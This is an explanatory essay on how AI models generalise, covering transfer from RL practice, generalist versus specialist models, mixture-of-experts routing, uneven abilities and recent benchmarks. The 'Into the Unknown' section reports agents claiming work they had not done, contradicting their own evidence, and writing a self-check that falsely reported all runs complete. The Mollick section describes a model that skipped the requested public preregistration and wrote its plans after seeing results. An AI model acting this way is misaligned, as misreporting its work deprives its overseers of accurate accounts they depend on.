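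The advantage formula shows why a model needs some prior ability. If every answer in a group is wrong, every *R* is zero, so no answer has an advantage and the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With the 16 attempts that Cheng and colleagues used, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one correct answer, but one that succeeds 0.1% of the time has less than a 2% chance. Li and colleagues had this problem with their hardest puzzles, so they gave partial credit for each correct cell to let training start.

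Cheng and colleagues review other experiments that support the same explanation. Some models improved at mathematics when researchers rewarded answers at random or rewarded wrong ones, and others improved after training on a single problem. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers teach no useful mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability. These effects were strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other model families.

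This reasoning may be circular, because researchers who use Qwen models do not know exactly what was in the pretraining data, and they infer that logic was rare partly because logic was hard to improve. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of pretraining from other possible causes. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, avoids the problem by controlling the pretraining as well. Reinforcement learning failed in contexts that were almost absent from pretraining, but it generalised well once those contexts made up more than about 1% of the data. If that holds for larger models, a developer could include a modest amount of pretraining data on a rare subject and then use reinforcement learning to make the model good at it.

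Reinforcement learning may also teach a model new skills. Researchers can test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and counting a success if any attempt is correct. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the untrained model should catch up when it has enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues' untrained 7-billion-weight model caught up at 64 attempts on competition mathematics, but the trained model kept its advantage on logic-grid puzzles. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that training taught the model something new, although they warn that the result depends on settings such as how much randomness the software allows in each answer.

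So pretraining and practice may differ in how much they transfer. The experiments mostly measure what a short period of practice adds, and they can't show whether a model's knowledge of law helped it learn history during pretraining. A model could benefit greatly from shared learning during pretraining and still need separate practice in every subject afterwards.

### Evidence from larger models

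All these experiments used small models by current standards, and most used Qwen. The results may not apply to frontier models, whose developers do not publish full accounts of their training. Hu and colleagues found that larger models did not transfer better than smaller ones, but their largest had only 32 billion weights.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that reinforcement learning on artificial agent tasks substantially improved a much larger model's scores on three outside benchmarks of general tool use. As in the smaller experiments, practice helped with new tasks of a similar kind. Training only on programming and web search did not improve those scores.

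*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that frontier developers increasingly train several specialists from the same starting model and then combine them into one network. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) lists separate specialists for mathematics, programming, science, tool use, long documents, human preferences and agentic reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that learned from more than ten specialists.

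To combine them, developers use a technique called on-policy distillation. The general model, or student, writes an answer, and the specialist in that subject calculates what probability it would have given to each possible next token. Training then reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities. DeepSeek-V4's developers measure the gap as

Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

where *p*(*v*) is the student's probability for token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the specialist's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two agree exactly.

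A student network trained to learn from several specialist networks can preserve nearly all of what they have learned. In *Branch and Consolidate*, a student that learned from six specialists kept 97.0% of their average improvement, while the best method of merging their weights directly kept 42.3%. The student is a single broad network, even though much of the training behind it took place in separate networks.

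Practice in one subject does not seem to improve all the others equally. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) compared five specialists built from the same model, which had 30 billion weights. Each was the best in its own subject and behind in the others. The two strongest overall had received broad fine-tuning before they specialised.

Developers also have practical reasons to train specialists separately. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) says that training one model on reasoning and agentic tasks together can create conflicts, so its developers trained two broad specialists and combined them. Joint training has looked better in small experiments. In Cheng and colleagues' study, a model trained on all six subjects usually matched or beat models trained on a single subject, though the researchers warned that interference might increase with more varied subjects.

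The order of training can matter too. When Yang and colleagues trained their model on science and then mathematics, it scored 25% in science, compared with 38% after science alone. In the reverse order, it scored 41%. Training on a mix of mathematics, science and logic gave an average of 72%, slightly above the 70% average of three separate models, while training on the three subjects in the worst order gave 56%. If training is well organised, a network can evidently hold several skills without much conflict, even when they do little to help one another.

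### Training on nearly everything

A developer could therefore build a very broad model without much transfer by training it on nearly every kind of task that people want done. Epoch quotes the technology writer Steve Newman, who asks how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", meaning training the model on those kinds of task.

Coverage alone might let a model handle most requests, because some kinds of request are much more common than others. Suppose people ask for 10,000 kinds of task, and the nth most common kind comes up 1/n as often as the most common. The 100 most common kinds would then account for 53% of all requests, and the 1,000 most common for 76%. A model trained on those 1,000 could handle three-quarters of requests without any transfer, and most users would reasonably call it general.

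The rest would be expensive to cover. In this example, the 1,000th kind of task comes up only a tenth as often as the 100th, but preparing the model for it might cost just as much. Transfer would reduce the cost because spending on one task would also improve performance on others. Without it, as Epoch puts it, developers have to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark. Models could keep improving in all fields, but only while revenue and investment covered the cost.

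The larger Cheng experiment gives some idea of how much broad coverage helps. The researchers trained a 7-billion-weight model on 92,000 examples from all six subjects, and it averaged 43.3% on 17 benchmarks, against 35.4% for the best comparable open model. It scored 39.4% on logic-grid puzzles, which were part of its training, while none of the three models it was compared with scored above 1%. But one of those models did better on the two benchmarks outside the six subjects. The 32-billion-weight version led on both, by 0.2 and 5.5 points, so a larger model may benefit more broadly from the same data.

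Training each of these models took 160 processors about three days, or roughly 11,500 processor-hours. Combining specialists can take far less computing. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) merged mathematics and programming specialists with 7 billion weights, using a few processor-hours for each, and the merged model kept most of their gains. Most of the work of achieving coverage is therefore likely to be in creating the specialists, which requires suitable problems and a reliable way to mark the answers. Cheng and colleagues, for example, kept only about 3,600 of 232,000 science questions after filtering.

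Coverage may also produce some transfer. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion weights improved more at mathematics when trained on 20,000 artificial programming problems of four types than when trained on 25,000 real contest problems. Variety seems to have mattered more than quantity, although the two sets of problems also differed in other ways.

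*EnvFactory* (2026) trained small models to use tools in 50, 75 or 85 simulated settings, and the models trained in more settings scored higher on unfamiliar tasks. The second gain was smaller than the first, which its developers describe as diminishing returns. But the second step added only 10 settings, compared with 25 in the first, so one would expect a smaller gain even if each new setting were equally useful.

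If transfer remains limited, progress in other fields would help a model less with a newly invented laboratory technique or a company's private software than it does with mathematics. The model might have the right general habits but too little relevant knowledge to use them. Someone would have to add the missing material to its training, and probably create practice tasks as well. Developers have good reason to pay for this in fields with many customers and answers that are easy to check. A small profession whose work is hard to check might have to wait much longer, or supply the training material itself.

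## Generalist models against specialist systems

A network that covers many fields could be worse in each of them than a network built for that field alone. Ideally, researchers would test this by training two networks of the same size with the same amount of computing, one on many fields and one on a single field, and comparing them in that single field. Published comparisons rarely do this. The general model is usually newer, much larger or both, so it may perform better for reasons that have little to do with breadth.

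### Programming contests

OpenAI has compared its own general and specialised models in competitive programming, in which contestants write short programs to solve algorithmic puzzles. It started with o1, a general reasoning model. To make a specialist, o1-ioi, the company gave o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems and added a procedure for choosing which answers to submit at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). It later tested o3, a newer general model, without that procedure. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives their ratings on Codeforces, the programming site on which GPT-4 had done so badly:

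| System | Rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with its selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

At the IOI, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. Software grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on 256 random inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. The system scored 213 points out of 600, compared with an average of 156 for programs picked at random.

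OpenAI gave o3 the same problems after the contest, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It wrote only about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing. During training, o3 had learned to check its fast program against a slower, simpler one that it also wrote, which replaced part of the hand-built procedure.

The later general model, o3, therefore beat the earlier specialist, o1-ioi, but OpenAI had trained o3 with far more computing than o1. Comparing o1 with o1-ioi is a fairer test of specialising, because both come from the same model. Specialising raised the rating by 541 points, and about three-quarters of that gain came from the selection procedure.

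Other developers still specialise models for contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that contest training raised one model's score on the 2025 IOI problems from 130 to 291. Five rounds of refining its answers brought the score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports reaching gold on the same contest with the open model gpt-oss-120b by adding a new method for grouping and ranking its answers. Specialising evidently still improves a given model's results, though the next general model may overtake them.

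### Medical images at similar sizes

Differences in model size are less of a problem in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* by Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025). They tested 18 models on 12 collections of medical images, including X-rays, tissue slides and eye scans, and mostly compared general and medical models of similar size from the same family. LLaVA-1.5 and its medical counterpart LLaVA-Med, for example, each have about 7 billion weights.

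The models had two kinds of task. One was diagnosis, scored by how often a model would rank a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it, so that guessing gives 50%. The other was answering multiple-choice or yes/no questions about an image. Some models also received a little extra training on examples of the task, which the researchers call adaptation. The table shows the general models' average lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

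| Comparison | Diagnosis | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model adapted | −4 (−11 to 3) | −7 (−12 to −1) |
| Only the general model adapted | +18 (5 to 31) | +9 (3 to 14) |
| Both adapted, on image types rare or new to the medical models | +5 (−1 to 11) | +6 (0 to 11) |

Without adaptation, the medical models were ahead, although their lead in diagnosis could be due to chance. The second row is weak evidence for breadth, because adapting a general model to one medical task specialises it. It does show that a hospital with labelled examples can specialise a general model with few resources. A fairer test would have adapted both kinds of model and compared them on the types of image the medical models were built for, but none of the study's main comparisons did this.

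The last row is some evidence that medical training makes a model less adaptable to unfamiliar images, though model size can affect this comparison too. On PAPILA, a set of retinal photographs, the general model BLIP-2 scored 86.7% after adaptation and the best medical model scored 81.3%. But BLIP-2 has about six times as many weights as the largest medical model in its family, and the other two general models averaged only 73.5%.

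Specialised training can also make a model perform worse. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared a general Llama 3.1 model with a version fine-tuned on medical text, each with 8 billion weights. The general model chose the right definition of a medical term 76.1% of the time and the medical version 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked whether a word was jargon, the general model scored 58.8% and the medical version 53.1%, while guessing would have scored 50%.

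In 367 of the 368 cases that only the general model got right, the medical version had called an ordinary word jargon. Keng and Sun closed the gap by adjusting how much individual parts of the network contributed to its answers, so the fine-tuning had probably changed how the model answered more than what it knew. Their result comes from a single medical model, and a better-trained one might have beaten the general model.

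### Laboratory science

The gap looks much larger in *Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE), a 2026 benchmark by Han, Zhang and colleagues. Its 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science test whether a model can draw justified conclusions from experimental evidence, such as a spectrum or a microscope image. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, compared with 25.0% for the four science-specialised models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 54.9%.

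Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of specialisation from those of size, training or settings. The general group includes flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, while all four specialists come from the Intern family, and one has only 35 billion weights. The 12-point gap may therefore reflect the developers' budgets as well as their training methods.

It is also debatable whether all four are specialists. One of them is Intern-S1-Pro, which its developers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory call a "Specializable Generalist". *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares it, as the general model, with a biology specialist on 21 tasks, such as predicting a protein's fluorescence or stability from its sequence. Although both models had learned from the same underlying biological data, Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 and the specialist 39.24, and the specialist did better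 on only four tasks.

Size is again a likely explanation. He, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Biology-Instructions*, built the specialist from a Llama model with 8 billion weights, whereas Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion, 125 times as many. Intern-S1-Pro's developers attribute its lead to its size and general reasoning. But they also rewrote the training data in more fluent language, and they ran no experiment to separate these causes. Nearly half of the average lead comes from two tasks. On one, protein fluorescence, the specialist scored 2.57 out of 100, which suggests that its training failed on that task and is weak evidence of what a specialist could achieve.

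Large general models do badly on the same benchmark if they have not been trained for it. According to *Intern-S1-Pro*, GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 12.0, so a specialist with 8 billion weights scored more than three times as high as either. Earlier, He and colleagues had found that GPT-4o did little better than chance on such tasks. On this kind of problem, size and breadth don't help a model much without the right training data.

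### Size as the price of breadth

If a general model outperforms a specialist because it is larger, the gain comes from its size rather than its breadth, but the extra size may also be offsetting a loss caused by breadth. The Intern-S1-Pro paper cites research on machine translation in which a model for hundreds of language pairs was 90 times the size of a model for one pair. The medical models' small lead over general models of similar size, before adaptation, is also consistent with such a loss. At a fixed size, a broader model probably performs somewhat worse in each field, and developers can make up for the loss by adding weights.

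A customer choosing between two finished models has no reason to care whether the better one leads because of its size. But the reason for the lead matters when judging whether learning many subjects makes a network better at each of them. None of these comparisons establishes that it does, and the transfer experiments described earlier are better evidence.

### What the "experts" in a mixture of experts do

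More weights normally mean more computing for every token. Many of the largest models avoid most of this cost with a design called a mixture of experts. In such a network, many layers contain a set of sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses among them. Each token goes through four steps in each of these layers:

1. The router multiplies the list of numbers that represents the token, *x*, by its own weights to produce a score for each expert.
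2. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. The *k* experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the others do nothing.
4. The layer adds up the chosen experts' outputs, giving more weight to those with higher probabilities: *y* = Σ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*), where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is an expert's output and *g*ᵢ is its weight.

Suppose there are four experts with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and *k* is 2. The first two process the token. Intern-S1-Pro's version rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, so their outputs receive weights of 0.625 and 0.375. Intern-S1-Pro uses eight experts per token in each layer, and only about 22 billion of its trillion parameters for each token.

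The router learns during training how to choose among sub-networks called "experts", and it makes a new choice for every token in every layer. A single sentence about kidney disease may therefore pass through many different experts. Despite the name, developers do not normally assign experts to subjects such as medicine or law.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) examined what experts respond to in two open models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. For each expert, they found the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted the features of all the experts into about 50 groups by meaning. A typical expert's 20 features fell into about 11 groups, compared with about 17 if features were assigned at random.

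They conclude that each expert handles a collection of largely unrelated topics, and they suggest two reasons:

- Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without getting in each other's way.
- Developers usually train the router to spread work evenly. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to send tokens from the same subject to many experts.

The test is a little too strict about what counts as a subject expert. A true specialist's features are supposed to fall into a single group, but with 50 groups, a sub-network devoted to medicine could reasonably span separate groups for anatomy, diseases and surgery. Still, 11 groups is much closer to the random figure than to one.

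Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, also reject the idea that experts correspond to broad fields, but they find each expert's work more coherent than the other study did. They used a language model to label hundreds of experts and concluded that many perform a narrow operation, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics.

There are partial exceptions. *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which tests a different routing method, describes a model with 1.3 billion weights in which one expert handled 78% of programming tokens and 65% of mathematical ones. Another handled 71% of proper nouns, a grammatical category rather than a subject. According to *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), routers that make one choice for a whole passage tend to group experts by topic, while routers that choose for each token divide the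 work more finely.

### Where specialists keep their lead

Specialist systems have their clearest advantage where the data look least like text or ordinary pictures. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. The company's weather model, GraphCast, takes in the state of the global atmosphere and predicts it six hours ahead. Physical simulators work with similar grids of numbers, such as the pressure and velocity at each point in a fluid. A chatbot can explain all of these subjects, but that is a different task from calculating a protein's structure or a storm's path.

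Some evidence comes from measurements that change over time, such as brain activity or a heartbeat. Turning them into text or pictures usually loses information, so Intern-S1-Pro has a separate component that reads the signals directly. On nine such tasks, Intern-S1-Pro beat every general model it was compared with, scoring 99.5 on one task where the next best model scored 72.5. But the other models were older or smaller ones, such as GPT-5-mini, so the result does not show how a current flagship would do.

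A general model can also use a specialist as a tool. *Tool-Augmented On-Policy Distillation for LLM Domain Adaptation in Sequence-Based Omics Tasks* (2026) describes language models that could coordinate specialised biology models, interpret their results and propose hypotheses. Researchers would then get predictions from the specialist and explanations from the generalist.

For a task that is always the same, a small specialist has the advantage of needing less computing. Zhong and colleagues added a simple classifier to general image models and raised their average diagnosis score on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, from 50.4%, which is no better than guessing, to 84.5%. One of these models, CLIP, has only 151 million weights. Intern-S1-Pro uses nearly 150 times as many for each token, so it would need far more computing to read the same number of X-rays.

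The small model needs labelled examples that somebody has to collect. CheXpert has more than 223,000 training images, and few clinics could produce nearly that many. Small adapted models also do less well when the questions vary. On MedXpertQA-MM, a difficult and varied set of medical questions, they scored lower than OpenAI's o3.

### A broad model for scientific data

Polymathic AI, a research project that began in 2023 with support from the Simons Foundation, is trying a third approach. Its models are broad, but they learn from scientific measurements and simulations instead of text and web images. Tompa, in *Building an AI That Understands the Universe*, describes several of them:

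- Walrus predicts how fluids and fluid-like systems change, from merging stars to sound waves and colonies of bacteria. It learned from the Well, a 15-terabyte collection of simulations.
- AION-1 learned from telescope images and other measurements of stars and galaxies. It can classify a galaxy by shape and estimate its distance, its mass and how fast it is forming stars.
- Other models predict activity on the surface of the sun and the effects of genetic mutations.

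Shirley Ho, who leads the project, compares this approach to learning languages, where someone who knows seven will find the eighth easy. In *Building an AI Polymath* (2026), she argues that science needs a single model that can use what it learns in one field to improve its predictions in another. Polymathic AI has not built that model yet. Walrus and AION-1 are separate networks, each broad only within its own part of science.

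Ho also proposes a test of transfer between fields. Researchers would train one model on field A and then on field B, and another only on B, using the same total computing for each. She reports that small and medium-sized tests of this general kind have already succeeded in fluid dynamics, where training first on biological fluids or ocean simulations improved predictions in aerodynamics and astrophysics.

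Ho gives no figures for these gains, and as the project's founder she has a stake in the result. The gains are plausible, though, because air, seawater and interstellar gas obey closely related equations. Galaxies and proteins have much less in common, so training a model on one may do little to improve its predictions about the other.

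## Uneven abilities and unfamiliar tasks

A general-purpose network can outscore specialist systems in several sciences and still miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph. Researchers use the term "jaggedness" for large differences in a model's performance between tasks that people find similarly hard. Solving easy problems and failing at hard ones does not count as jaggedness.

The word covers four patterns:

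- Differences between fields. In the profile from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.
- Differences between similar tasks in one field. A model may answer a legal question correctly and get a slightly reworded version wrong.
- Differences between repeated attempts at one task. Software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer in the morning and a wrong one in the afternoon.
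- Differences between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A model may do well on whatever resembles its training data and badly on a task that does not, however simple the task looks to a person.

Users can work around some of these errors more easily than others. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, asking three times and taking the majority answer raises that to about 97%. Asking again doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

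### From a "jagged frontier" to "Jagged AGI"

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared the work of 758 management consultants with and without an AI model. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), the AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar. The frontier is the boundary between these two groups of tasks, and it is jagged because similar-looking tasks can fall on opposite sides. Because the experiment measured people working with a model, the worse results reflect the consultants' misplaced trust as well as the model's mistakes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later used "jagged intelligence" to describe the uneven performance of the models themselves.

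Three years later, the failures are harder to describe. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who worked on the consultant experiment, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch in November 2026 and wrote about it in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defined AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, which leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. He judged that the model "almost" met this definition, and called it "Jagged AGI".

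In one trial, Mollick asked Fable to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys and a knob into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for this. The model learned from the code of the keyboard's two companion apps how to change the lights and detect turns of the knob, then wrote six playable games on the first attempt.

Mollick then asked Fable for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had come up with the plan. But he stopped before the launch, partly because he worried that the business would take customers'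 money without giving them anything of quality, so the trial did not test whether the model could run a company.

The model's weaknesses were in taste and judgement. Mollick asked for an enjoyable website based on a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model's explanation of why a poem's rhythm mattered left out what Auden had written on the subject. The model fixed each problem within minutes once it was pointed out, but identified none of them unprompted.

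An original research paper by Fable had similar faults. It found that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50, though no person has fully checked these findings. Mollick thought the design was clever, and better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because Fable had answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked Fable to register its methods publicly in advance, but it kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

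These are one expert's impressions of tasks he chose himself, without scores or a comparison group. However, the newsletter thezvi describes a similar gap in a rival model. According to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wants.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

Mollick's further claim that jaggedness is no longer about simple errors is nearly true for text, but much less so for pictures. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, some with images. In one prompt, models had to say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. In another, they had to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

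The researchers, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, grouped the prompts into 136 families of four closely related versions. They gave each family a generous score, which credits the model if it succeeds at least once, and a strict score, which requires it to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related versions. The five best models got 96 to 98% of single answers right and 100% on the generous score. On the strict score they averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that this was GPT-6.2 Astra, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

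Simple arithmetic explains some of that gap. A model that answers correctly with probability *p* gets *n* independent answers in a row right with probability *p*ⁿ. When *p* is 0.98, that is 92% for four answers and 72% for 16. A strict score of 92.4% could therefore result from occasional errors alone, though these still matter to someone who needs every answer to be right.

Models also do worse on the exam than they would on ordinary simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that models tend to get wrong. Each family started from an original prompt that had produced at least one wrong answer in 20 runs, four on each of five models from earlier in 2026. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. The tasks had to be ones that most people can complete, which is a weaker standard than everyone getting them right every time.

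Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many of the prompts require visual perception. But giving models more time to reason also helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols, which again suggests that perception is a weakness.

Consistency falls further on professional work. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet-analysis test correctly on all five attempts. One question requires the model to work out from expenditure reports what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. This score could reflect different kinds of unevenness. If every question were equally hard, each attempt would have about a 91% chance of being correct (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). If the model always answered some questions correctly and never the others, its accuracy would be only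 62.5%, but users could learn which questions to avoid.

### Strong with words, weak with pictures

The weakness in vision goes back several generations. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave parts of a standard adult intelligence test to six models from 2024 and earlier, and clinical psychologists marked the answers. On a scale where the average person scores 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 for verbal comprehension, higher than 99.9% of people. It scored 81, at the 10th percentile, for perceptual reasoning, which includes completing visual patterns and spotting what is missing from a picture. The other five models were below the 1st percentile for perceptual reasoning.

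Several models had already reached the maximum score for working memory, so the researchers built a harder set of nine tests with 428 questions. The human test stops at lists of nine items, while the new one goes up to 1,600. Across six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, the odds of a correct answer rose more than fiftyfold. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a fiftyfold rise would take a model from 50% correct to 98%.

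That figure describes average progress and cannot show unevenness, because the calculation assumes that a newer model improves by the same factor on every test. Of the 428 questions, 184 test vocabulary. Scores on the separate tests are more informative. One test describes a set of balanced scales in words and asks which shapes would balance the last one. Another uses pictures to pose problems with the same mathematical structure. Newer Gemini models came close to mastering the verbal version but improved much more slowly on the visual one. They made little progress on a test of spotting missing parts of a picture. OpenAI's models, up to GPT-5.4, showed a similar pattern on the visual tests.

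Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that models reason well with language-like symbols but lack a general ability to reason about quantities in whatever form they appear. A simpler explanation is that the models misread the drawings, which would lead to wrong answers even if their reasoning were faultless. Asking each model to describe the scales before solving the problem would help to show whether it misread the drawing or reasoned badly.

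They also suspect that the networks' design limits their vision, and that larger networks and more data may not overcome this. But they acknowledge that poor visual training data could produce the same results, and the study doesn't rule this out. If poor data is the cause, the gap would probably close sooner, since developers can buy better data much more easily than they can invent a new kind of network.

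### Research without an answer key

A model needs more than knowledge of a field to carry out a whole project in it. To test this ability, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere asked ten scientists, nearly all with links to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the 15 resulting problems, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. All of them needed only computing, and to the scientists' knowledge, nobody had published any of the follow-ups.

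Nine AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) each wrote a paper on every problem. They had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit. If an agent stopped early, software restarted it up to five times. GPT-6 Astra then marked each paper four times against conditions that the scientist had approved and the agent had seen in advance.

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, only one was complete, and none met the scientist's standard. The text did not match the code in 90 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and 68 papers claimed work the agent had not done.

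Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a series of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a checking program that copied its list from the launcher instead of the plan. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, and the model relied on that result in later reviews.

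The marking was very strict, because a paper failed if it missed a single condition. GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of the integrity conditions across its papers, but only 11 of its 15 papers passed the integrity check. When papers needed to meet only 90% of the conditions, 87% of its papers passed on integrity, 53% on completeness and 27% on the scientist's standard. Of the 135 papers, 128 had missing or inadequate files, such as a dated plan or a training log. The instructions asked for those files, so omitting them is a failure, but it is not bad science in the way that inventing results is.

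No scientists wrote the same follow-ups under the same rules, so it is unclear how many human papers would pass. Astra also marked its own papers, so its first place deserves some caution. Still, the improvement between generations is encouraging. The number of papers that passed the integrity check rose from zero for Claude Opus 5 to four for Opus 5.5, and from six for GPT-5.6 Sol to 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

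### How a hard task can be easier than a simple one

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) built a language model small enough to show one cause of uneven abilities. He used the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. A conventional program solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and Bhatia trained the model to predict each next move in those solutions.

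The network then solved 99.9% of new random boards. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests, it played exactly the moves the conventional program would have chosen. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it could not have memorised the answers. Yet when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

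Nearly solved boards are easy for people but were almost absent from the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of completion, so a million boards would probably contain none. Commercial models learn from far more varied data than this network did, and their developers can add easy examples once they know these are missing. But such examples could still be missing wherever a task is so simple that people rarely write it down.

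Gans offers a more general account. Imagine tasks arranged along a line, with similar tasks close together. The model knows the right answer at scattered points and has to estimate the answers in between. For a task *x* between two neighbouring known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

σ²(*x*) = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

The error is zero at either end and largest in the middle, and its average across the gap is one-sixth of the gap's length.

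Users encounter long gaps more often than the average gap length suggests, because long gaps take up more of the line. Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and the average underfoot falls to 3.4 metres, but 80% of the distance is still on the longer spans. Similarly, a bigger model could make smaller errors everywhere and remain just as uneven in relative terms.

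That conclusion depends on the new points following the same pattern as the old ones. Developers look for failures and train on them, which tends to fill the longest gaps first. If the pylons were all 5 metres apart, the average span and the average span underfoot would both be 5 metres. Gans therefore treats more regular coverage as a separate route to improvement, alongside scale. But developers can only fill the gaps they find, and a task nobody has thought to test may fall in a very long one.

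### Games without instructions

Testers have to invent new tasks to measure how models cope with unfamiliar ones. ARC-AGI, Chollet's puzzle series, is based on his view that intelligence is efficient learning. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes these versions as tests of passive fluid intelligence, and the third as a test of adapting to new interactive environments.

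ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and seeing what changes on the screen, then use that knowledge to win. People have solved all of the games. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness around it. The November scores for GPT-6.2 Astra differ in the same way:

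| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

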